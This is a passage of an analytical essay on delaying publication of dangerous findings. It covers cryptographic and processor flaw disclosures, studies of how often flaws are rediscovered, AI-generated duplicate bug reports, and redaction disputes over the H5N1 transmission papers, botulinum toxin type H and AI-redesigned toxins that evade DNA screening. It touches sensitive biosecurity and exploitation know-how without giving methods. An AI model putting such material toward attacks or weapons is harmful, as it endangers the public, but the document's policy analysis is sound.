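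The paper appeared on 12 August 2015, two years after the planned date and more than 25 months after the injunction. As a condition of its release, the authors removed one sentence, which Verdult said described a component of the calculations on the chip. According to the abstract, the paper still reveals the cipher "in full", so either the cut was small or the abstract was not updated. This counts as publication by the authors with a redaction, although they had never wanted to withhold anything.

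The two-year delay probably protected few cars. Bitdefender noted that a program containing the secret algorithm had been on the internet since 2009, so skilled thieves could have studied it long before the court stepped in. In a 2015 article based on the paper, published in USENIX's magazine ;login:, the researchers wrote that the first published attack on a secret cipher often follows within weeks of its workings coming out. Thieves who needed complete instructions did have to wait, but the flaw was in a chip inside the key, which owners could not fix by downloading a patch. The researchers understood that the manufacturer had taken measures against some of the attacks that exploited badly configured chips, which would mainly help cars that had not yet been sold.

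### ROCA

In January 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak encryption keys. An attacker could work out the private key from the public one and use it to impersonate the owner or forge a signature. The library was in security chips for computers, smartcards and national identity cards. On their page about the flaw, *ROCA* (2017), the researchers say they confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher.

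In 2017, researchers found a flaw, known as ROCA, in the way Infineon chips generated RSA keys. They told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before making it public. On 16 October they announced the flaw and released a tool that let people check their own keys, but they withheld the attack method until they presented it at a conference in early November. By then Microsoft, Google and other companies had released updates.

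The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange tested how much the notice revealed. They report in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) that they had the main ideas within a day, although they were busy with other things. They started from the checking tool. On 21 October Bernstein (2017) posted that they had working attack code, and two days later he reported a version 5 to 25 per cent faster than the one in the announcement. They sent the code to the ROCA team and did not publish it. Like the Megamos researchers, they posted only fingerprints of what they had found.

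The ROCA team released its full paper on schedule on 30 October, 14 days after the notice. By then two outsiders, Bernstein and Lange, had reconstructed the attack in five days, and others may have reconstructed it without saying so. Bernstein and Lange wrote up their work on 5 November. They stress that it was not independent, and say that the notice had contained what was, from a security perspective, "the critical information in the paper". The team could hardly have left this out, because people needed the tool to find out whether their keys were safe.

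The delay also ended too soon for at least one large group of users. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with such keys and did not block them until 3 November, four days after the paper came out and 13 days after Bernstein's note about working code. Bernstein and Lange guessed that serious attackers had found the weakness years earlier, because a paper from August 2016 had reported that Infineon's keys were visibly not random. They offered no evidence that any attacker had done so.

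### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the design of most modern processors that could let one program steal passwords and other secrets from another. Jann Horn of Google discovered them in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018), and warned the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM in June. This time the companies announced nothing while they worked on patches. They planned to reveal the flaws and release the patches together on 9 January 2018.

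Other researchers reported the same flaws before then. According to a report quoted by Gruber (2018), Intel told a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria that they were the fourth group to report this kind of attack within months. Paul Kocher, who had found Spectre independently, called the timing "a crazy coincidence" and saw no reason someone could not have found it years earlier.

According to the researchers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, three teams discovered Meltdown independently, but the Graz team had a clue from the patches for Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Linux is developed in public, so the companies had to submit their patches where everyone could read them. Michael Schwarz of the Graz team told the Taipei Times that the developers did not always explain what the changes were for, and that he and his colleagues wondered why the developers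 were pushing so hard. The team concluded that the companies were rushing to fix a much bigger problem in secret. By the definitions used here, the Graz team was therefore partly reconstructing the flaw, whereas Kocher appears to have rediscovered Spectre without such a clue.

Other people noticed the same clue. Willison (2018) quotes one observer's remark that a change to Linux looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". On 2 January the technology site The Register reported that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw. After a day of speculation, Google and the other finders published the details on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. This was about seven months after Horn warned the chipmakers and between eight and nine months after Horn's discovery.

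The people who found the flaws published the details themselves, but outsiders forced them to do so days earlier than planned. The early release seems to have done little damage. Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* reports that Microsoft already had fixes for 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it supported. But Communications of the ACM described companies as still "scrambling to roll out patches". Spectre was also harder to fix than Meltdown, because software patches could stop only specific known exploits.

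### Hints and patches compared

| Case | Date planned for details | Details public | Time bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky's DNS flaw | 6 August 2008 | 21 July 2008 | 13 days | Reconstruction, then a leak |
| Forged certificate | None fixed | 11 March 2009 | 71 days | Published by owners; separate variant in Flame |
| Megamos | August 2013 | 12 August 2015 | 25 months from the injunction | Published by owners, less one sentence |
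| ROCA | Start of November 2017 | 30 October 2017 | 14 days | Published by owners after a private reconstruction |
| Meltdown and Spectre | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 | 8 to 9 months from the discovery | Published early by owners after several rediscoveries |

The DNS case is the best evidence that announcing a flaw narrows the search for it. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, notes that the flaw had gone undetected for around 25 years. After the announcement and the patch, De Boer found it in 51 hours. Infineon's library had been in use since at least 2012, and Bernstein and Lange developed an attack on it within five days of the notice. The hints and the sudden attention of very good researchers both contributed to that speed, and their effects cannot be separated in these cases. Horn and Kocher, however, found Spectre within months of each other without an announcement.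 Studies of large numbers of flaws are needed to show how often such coincidences happen.

People who find flaws can't simply remove the hints, because defenders need most of them. Owners of Infineon chips needed a checking tool to tell which keys to replace, and Linux users needed a public patch to be protected. Kaminsky's group did the most to disguise a fix, but one determined reader saw through it in about two days.

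The speed of the repair mattered more than the finders' secrecy. A handful of certification authorities could stop using MD5 within weeks, and Microsoft could send its Meltdown patches to Windows users automatically. Repairing DNS depended on thousands of separate operators, and a quarter of their servers still lacked the fix four months later. Volkswagen obtained by far the longest publication delay of the five cases, but its customers had no easy way to repair the product.

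## How often two parties find the same software flaw

In 2017 two teams tried to measure how often people independently find the same software flaw, as Horn and Kocher both found Spectre. The teams were addressing a dispute over whether governments should keep secret the flaws their agencies find or report them to the software's makers. If other people soon find the same flaws, secrecy gains little and exposes the public to attack.

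### A private stockpile

A zero-day is a flaw for which no patch exists, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied 207 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group they call BUSBY. They looked for signs that other people had found the same flaws.

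By March 2016 about 40 per cent of the flaws had become public, including a few that BUSBY had disclosed itself. Ablon and Bogart calculated a yearly figure by imagining an owner who removes flaws that have become public from the stockpile every 365 days. In the median year, the owner would lose 5.76 per cent of the stockpile, though the years varied a lot (the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points). An owner who did this every 90 days would lose a median of 0.87 per cent each time.

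They also estimated how long a flaw stays out of public knowledge after it is discovered, using the 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear status. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the system it affected reliably predicted how long this took, although 127 cases may be too few to show a pattern.

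Another 21 exploits stopped working on current versions of the software because its makers had rewritten the code, apparently without noticing the flaws.

### Public bug reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the records of people who report flaws to software makers. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. Each rediscovered flaw counted once, however many duplicate reports it had. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws were rediscovered.

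| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The low figure for OpenSSL may reflect poor records. Two teams found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

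These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original, published in July 2017, relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. After criticism from reviewers, the authors checked the Chrome records by hand and filtered the Firefox ones again. The rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points.

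Herr and colleagues also dropped a much bolder claim from the July version. They had applied their rates to an estimate of how many flaws the NSA holds, and suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure mattered most to the policy dispute. In the revision, which barely changed the measured rates, they explain that no public research shows how the government's flaws differ from ordinary ones, so any such figure is a guess.

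### Why the two rates differ

The gap between the estimates is larger over three months than over a year. A second party reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws within three months of the first report. RAND's figure for 90 days was below 1 per cent.

Much of the gap probably exists because BUSBY and Google collected different kinds of flaws. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into working exploits, whereas people report all sorts of flaws to Google, including some that an attacker could not easily use. Flaws that are easier to find also get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent of the next most severe.

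The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when the maker received two reports of the same flaw, even if both arrived before the flaw was public. Ablon and Bogart counted one only when somebody made the flaw public. Their count therefore misses any spy agency that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, and governments that stockpile flaws worry most about rivals who do the same. Bug reports similarly miss flaws found by criminals, who do not report them.

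The gap between the two teams' rates is harder to explain because they watched for a second finder for different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only until the maker released a patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that a patch could take as little as seven days. RAND could follow a flaw for years and still found a lower yearly rate.

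Some people in the business thought RAND's estimate of a flaw's lifetime was too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Herr and colleagues objected that RAND's dataset was small and secret, so nobody else could repeat the analysis.

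Even reliable evidence that two parties rarely find the same flaw would not settle the policy dispute. Ablon and Bogart point out that software may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom pick the same one. In that case, reporting one flaw protects people only slightly, because an attacker can find another. But a government that keeps a flaw secret still risks that one of the few others who find it will be dangerous.

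### The chance that a flaw stays secret

If other people find a flaw at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that nobody else has found it after t years is e^(−rt). At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance after three years is e^(−0.057 × 3), or about 84 per cent. At ten times that rate, it would be e^(−0.57 × 3), or about 18 per cent.

The tenfold rate is only an illustration, but it implies an average life of 1/0.57 years, or about 21 months, which is longer than Brown's estimate from experience.

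The 84 per cent estimate looks too high even for BUSBY's own flaws, a quarter of which became public within 18 months. An average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of 1/6.9, or about 14.5 per cent a year, which leaves about 65 per cent unknown after three years. The two RAND figures differ partly because one is a median across uneven years. The yearly calculation also included exploits of uncertain status and exploits that had stopped working after a code rewrite, which the lifetime calculation left out. For a flaw that stays in the product, 65 per cent is probably the better estimate.

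The formula also assumes that a flaw is as likely to come out in its fifth year as in its first month. Ablon and Bogart judged that a constant rate fitted their data reasonably well, but it does not fit the bug reports. A second party had reported 13.9 per cent of the Android flaws within a month. At that pace, the total would have passed 80 per cent within a year, but it reached only 21.9 per cent. This is partly because rediscoveries were no longer counted once a flaw was patched, and probably also because some flaws are much easier to find than others and people find those first. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year may therefore be less likely to come out in any given month than a new one.

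### From publication to attack

Other figures measure how soon attackers use a flaw after a patch comes out or after the flaw enters CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Google's security analysts calculate an average, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* tracks it back to 2018. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives the time until a flaw joins the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws under attack. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck uses a broader list of known attacks in *State of Exploitation 2026* and a follow-up, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (both 2026).

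| Measure | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack | Help Net Security | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |
| Median time from publication to CISA's list | Rapid7 | 8.5 days in 2024 | 5.0 days in 2025 |
| Median time from publication to first known attack | Garrity | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
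| Share attacked on or before the day of publication | Garrity | 23.6% in 2024, 29% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |

A negative number means attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. The averages and medians differ widely because they cover different lists of flaws, and Garrity's list includes old flaws that attackers first used years after publication. Attacks are generally starting sooner, although the share of flaws attacked by the day of publication fell back in early 2026 to about its 2024 level.

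None of these figures is a rediscovery rate. They cover only flaws known to have been attacked, and the number of those in the first half of 2026 was equal to 1.4 per cent of the number of flaws published in that period. Defenders also sometimes learn of a flaw from the attack itself, in which case only one party has found it independently.

Withholding details after a patch cannot stop attackers who already know about the flaw, but it may slow others. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches shipped in July 2025, and that three more used it afterwards.

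### React2Shell

On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw, which became known as React2Shell, had the maximum severity score of 10 and let an outsider run code on servers using some of React's newer features. The React team had a fix by 1 December and worked with hosting companies on temporary protection before making the flaw public on 3 December. In its announcement, React (2025) promised further details once the fix had been rolled out. Davidson (2025) also held back the method in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a page about the flaw, explaining, "We're giving people time to patch".

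They got about 30 hours. A researcher using the name maple3142 published a working exploit on 4 December, almost certainly reconstructed with help from the patch. Davidson released the original exploits several hours later. According to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), CISA added the flaw to its list on 5 December.

At RAND's yearly rate, the chance of an outsider finding a particular flaw in any given 30 hours is about one in 5,000. React2Shell is atypical because it attracted exceptional attention. But like Kaminsky's DNS flaw, it helps explain why the 2017 rates are a poor guide to how long details stay secret after an announcement. Those rates mostly concern flaws that nobody had announced.

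Some attackers may not have needed the public exploit. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) describes attempts to use the flaw within hours of the announcement. These attempts may have come from people who had already worked out the method or from people trying code that did not work. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) says the first wave of exploits consisted almost entirely of useless ones generated by AI. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had accepted 128 published exploits and rejected another 127.

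Davidson warned that the false exploits could also mislead defenders, because people who tested their servers with them might wrongly conclude that the servers were safe. Davidson would not yet share a method that could tell them for certain, and only advised them to patch if in doubt.

### Duplicate reports since AI began finding flaws

In 2026 people began using AI systems to find flaws in large numbers, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, soon noticed more duplicates. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, and the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau said duplicates now arrived daily, which had "never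 happened before".

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day.

This is strong evidence that rediscovery of Linux flaws has become more common. But Tarreau and Torvalds do not give the share of flaws that more than one person reported, so nobody can compare their accounts directly with the 12.7 per cent from 2017. Herr and colleagues deliberately counted duplicates found through a shared tool in that study, reasoning that attackers can use the same tools.

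Some of the increase in duplicate reports would have happened even if everybody had used different tools. If people pick flaws at random from the same large pool, five times as many reports produce roughly 25 times as many matching pairs. But with only five to ten reports a day, random searching would seldom produce two reports of the same flaw on the same day. The same-day matches suggest that similar AI tools are leading people to the same flaws.

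More duplicate discoveries do not necessarily mean more attacks. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had discovered with help from AI. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for all flaws. Attackers may still use more of them, since they often take months to use a flaw.

Linux developers now require people to publicly report flaws found with AI instead of sending them to the private list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. This makes sense if anyone with the same tool can find the flaw within hours. The case for public reporting is weaker when only a restricted model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, can find the flaw, because most outsiders cannot repeat the search until they have a model as good.

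## Withheld details in virology and toxin research, 2011 to 2026

A vaccine or antitoxin can take years to develop, far longer than most software patches, so biologists who find something dangerous have a stronger reason than programmers to withhold the details while others prepare a defence. Withholding them is also harder in biology, because the laboratories that would develop the defence usually need those details.

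In 2011 a US government board proposed publishing only part of two bird flu papers and giving the rest to approved readers. American policy had no provision for this. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the gap to a directive that the Reagan administration issued in 1985, under which the government either classified research or left scientists free to publish it.

### The H5N1 papers

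The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it have died. It does not spread easily from person to person, and until 2011 scientists did not know whether it could spread efficiently among mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that it could by producing altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

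The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both manuscripts. On 20 December 2011, officials announced that the board had advised redacting the experimental details. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back.

The board had unanimously recommended publishing the conclusion without the details. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to cause a pandemic, and they thought the conclusion alone would still alert the world to the threat.

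On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause. They stopped experiments meant to make the virus spread more easily among mammals, and all work with viruses that already spread this way. The pause lasted about a year. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* dates its end to early 2013, after which papers on similar experiments appeared.

The board still wanted the details shared with people who had a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who monitor flu viruses for dangerous changes. US officials were supposed to set up a secure way to do this.

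### Why officials gave up on vetted access

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, journal editors and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security.

According to their report, vetted access would have required somebody to set criteria, check applicants, deliver the information securely and make sure recipients kept it confidential. No organisation had this job, and the recipients would have been scattered across countries with different laws. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions American and Dutch export rules as one obstacle. The participants agreed that nobody could build such a system quickly and thought health authorities needed the information soon.

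Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This objection is more serious than the practical one, because more time would not have removed it. But a redacted paper might still have hindered people without the necessary knowledge.

The WHO had its own reasons to favour openness. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, its member states had adopted an agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research. Both teams had obtained their viruses through a WHO network, and keeping the results from the countries most at risk could have damaged the agreement. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant quoted in CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), thought the WHO's interest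 in protecting the agreement and the heavy involvement of scientists would both incline the study group against restrictions.

The group preferred to publish both papers in full, but only after officials had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. Two Americans at the meeting did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious-disease institute.

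### The board's reversal and the dissenters

Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their manuscripts, and the government reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March. By then, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had essentially ruled out vetted access. Members could vote only for full publication or none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

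NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health authorities monitor wild viruses. And if the United States appeared to be hiding useful information, other countries might cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

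The six dissenters concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's viruses did appear to have both properties. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. They also expected little immediate benefit from publication. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

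Even the majority, who voted to publish Fouchier's manuscript in full, wanted some information withheld. Fouchier had told the board about results that were not in the manuscript, and the board advised against adding anything to the paper that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, directed a centre for infectious-disease research at the University of Minnesota. In a letter dated 12 April, which somebody leaked, he told the NIH that its agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by Osterholm's own centre, describes his complaints:

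- The experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the decision affected their own work.
- Nobody from frontline bird flu surveillance was there to assess the claim that the mutations would help.
- The classified security briefing did not cover rogue or irresponsible scientists.

Osterholm thought officials had been more interested in getting out of a dilemma than in weighing the risks, though he did not allege a sinister motive. He thought they had only postponed the dispute until Fouchier's next paper. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

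Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge on 25 April. According to CIDRAP, she wrote that her staff had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. Osterholm said he had recommended independent experts whom the NIH did not invite, but Patterson said it had received no such suggestions from him. She added that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance work, and that many members had found the briefing thorough.

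Patterson replied to the complaint about conflicts of interest that the board itself consisted of impartial experts. This only partly answers the complaint, because those experts still relied on the speakers for technical advice. But a biased agenda would not fully explain the reversal, because the authors had clarified their results and the compromise that every member had supported in December was no longer available. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 12 would have chosen that compromise again.

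### Publication and the Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) said the information had clear value for public health and must reach the people who could use it.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending his paper abroad as an export under European rules against the spread of weapons. Fouchier argued that his work was basic research, which those rules exempt. He first vowed to submit the paper without a licence. That could have brought up to six years in prison, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April, as reported in CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication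 of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the timeline published by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. Those dates were 134 and 185 days after the government announced the board's request. Fouchier's details were published about nine months after his talk in Malta, but some of that time would have gone to ordinary review and editing.

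The delay was too short for anyone to develop and stockpile a new vaccine, but the US government used it to adopt a policy, released on 29 March, under which agencies regularly review research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Such reviews can catch a problem before the experiments produce results that would have to be withheld.

A much longer delay might not have kept the findings secret. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News, 2012) quotes Fouchier as saying that the two teams had found some of the same mutations, which was "a shock to me and to Yoshi". The teams had done different experiments, so this was partly independent rediscovery, and it happened before anyone withheld details.

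The Dutch courts never settled whether a government may require a licence for such a paper. Erasmus Medical Center sued, and a district court sided with the government in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015, holding that the centre had no case because it had applied for the licence and received it.

### The botulinum toxin that existing antitoxin could stop

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, causes paralysis and is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists identified the seventh type in 1970, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins against all seven in case of a terrorist attack. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, type H, from a baby with botulism. They found that the available antitoxins did not neutralise it.

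According to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the authors themselves proposed leaving out the new botulinum toxin's gene sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to deposit such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception and planned to publish the sequence once there was an antitoxin.

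One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but advised the authors to wait a year or two and publish everything together. Fouchier similarly asked in Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*, "Why rush now?" David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, answered that the finding was important enough to tell other scientists. Waiting would have avoided publicizing a toxin with no known treatment, but doctors would not have known to look for it.

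The California department initially told the media that federal agencies were responsible for the decision to withhold the sequence, but retracted this claim in April 2014 after questions from NPR, the American public radio network. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that Arnon had met officials from several agencies on 29 May 2012. Robert Tauxe of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) understood that the officials had not recommended withholding the sequence.

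The officials did want the bacterial strain, so that they could test the stockpiled antitoxins against it. The CDC first asked for it in 2011. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, an NIH biodefence official, wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the unproductive conversations continued.

Other laboratories had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence and said that even part of it would have improved diagnosis worldwide. By his account, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that without access to the materials, nobody could judge whether the toxin was new. The editors replied that they had never intended to deny reputable scientists access and had expected the authors to share.

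| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks for the strain |
| 29 May 2012 | Federal officials ask Arnon for it at a meeting |
| October 2013 | The journal publishes the papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Government scientists publish the sequence; the CDC says existing antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their tests |

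The botulinum toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid of two known types, as Rummel had suspected. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Tauxe explained that the part the immune system recognises was very similar to type A, so the stockpiled antitoxin worked.

The CDC waited at least two years for the strain, then found within a year that an antitoxin already existed. If the strain had arrived at the end of 2011 and the tests had taken as long, the CDC would have known this by the end of 2012, about nine months before the papers came out, and the journal would have had no reason to omit the sequence. The researchers would not release the sequence until there was an antitoxin, but by refusing to share the strain they kept others from finding this out sooner.

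Most of this delay came from withholding the bacteria, which the CDC needed for its tests, rather than from redacting the paper. But the missing sequence also hindered other researchers. Johnson said his laboratory could have used it to study the toxin directly.

Keim, who no longer chaired the NSABB, drew the same distinction in a 2015 commentary described by CIDRAP News. He praised the redaction as a way to warn people of a danger without telling them how to create it. But he thought the California team could have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publication, and shared the sequence under confidential agreements. Instead, other scientists had to determine the sequence again, and Food and Drug Administration researchers published it 14 months after the original papers. This case came closest to reconstruction of the withheld details, since the researchers worked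 from the California team's own discovery, but the CDC's early results had already shown that the sequence was much less dangerous than first thought.

The California team had grounds for alarm, though Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's study, guessed that the team had tested an older and possibly weaker antitoxin. If type H had been untreatable, 14 months of secrecy could have been valuable. The department said that it rarely dealt with such discoveries and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. That is a better reason for withholding the sequence from the public than for withholding the strain from the CDC.

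*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) concludes that too much caution can make a danger harder to assess. It leans towards at least limited disclosure for botulinum toxin type H, because the worst plausible outcome was a terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, and turning the sequence into a weapon would have taken considerable skill. It finds H5N1 harder to judge, because publishing the experimental details could help someone who wanted to start a pandemic, while withholding them could hamper people watching for a natural one.

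### How well sharing on request works

The botulinum team was unusually worried, but scientists often fail to share even ordinary data. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica and colleagues (2022) contacted researchers who had said in 1,792 biomedical papers that they were willing to share their data. Only 14 per cent replied, and 6.8 per cent supplied the data.

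Most of those authors were not hiding anything dangerous. Some had probably changed jobs, lost the files or didn't want to spend time preparing them for a stranger. A scientist who asks for an urgent public-health reason might get a better response. But researchers with a dangerous result have the same reasons not to reply, and also a security reason to refuse. A promise to share on request is therefore weak evidence that other scientists will be able to check the work.

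Recipients can also leak what they are given, as happened in 2023 with the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA. An author who decides each request alone has to guard against leaks while judging people who may be competitors. Keim warned against obstructing rivals for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". He suggested giving sensitive data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the authors must release it.

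### Managed access through IBBIS

Microsoft researchers later used a third party of this kind for a study of companies that make DNA to order. These companies screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, describes the confidential project, which began in late 2023. In computer simulations, the team found that AI could redesign toxins so that the screening systems might miss them.

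The team told the defenders before publishing its paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months on a patch, which went to DNA-synthesis companies around the world. Software researchers practise the same kind of coordinated disclosure, and it worked here for a similar reason. The defence was itself software, so a limited number of companies could install it without waiting for a new drug.

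The researchers left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, to control access. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Microsoft also provided for material to be released once it no longer poses a meaningful risk, and for a successor to take over if IBBIS closes.

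These terms deal with most of the questions that the WHO group could not resolve in 2012, including who decides, by what criteria, and how to keep the information confidential. But the Microsoft team had an easier task because it had many months to make arrangements, and the companies that most needed protection had the patch before the paper came out. Public-health laboratories in many countries would have needed vetted access to the H5N1 papers within weeks, and refusing one of them could have caused a diplomatic dispute.

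IBBIS is more independent than an author acting alone, but it had a part in the research. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored the paper, as Microsoft notes in its podcast about the project. To judge how well the arrangement works, outsiders would need to know how many people have applied, how many were successful and how long they waited. Good written terms would not help legitimate researchers much if they had to wait two years, as the CDC did for the botulinum strain.

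### Proposals for tiers of data and tools

Two proposals from early 2026 would extend tiered access well beyond a single paper. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the security organisation NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that access to each AI tool for biology should depend on how risky the tool is. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science*, proposes restricting access to the riskiest biological data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two proposals as complementary ways to decide who should be able to use increasingly capable biological AI.

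Existing tools are easier to control than datasets, because developers can offer structured access to a tool, whereas approved users of a dataset often receive their own copy. But restricting data could also limit future tools, since developers would lack the data to train them. Restrictions would do less about data that are already public, including the H5N1 papers.

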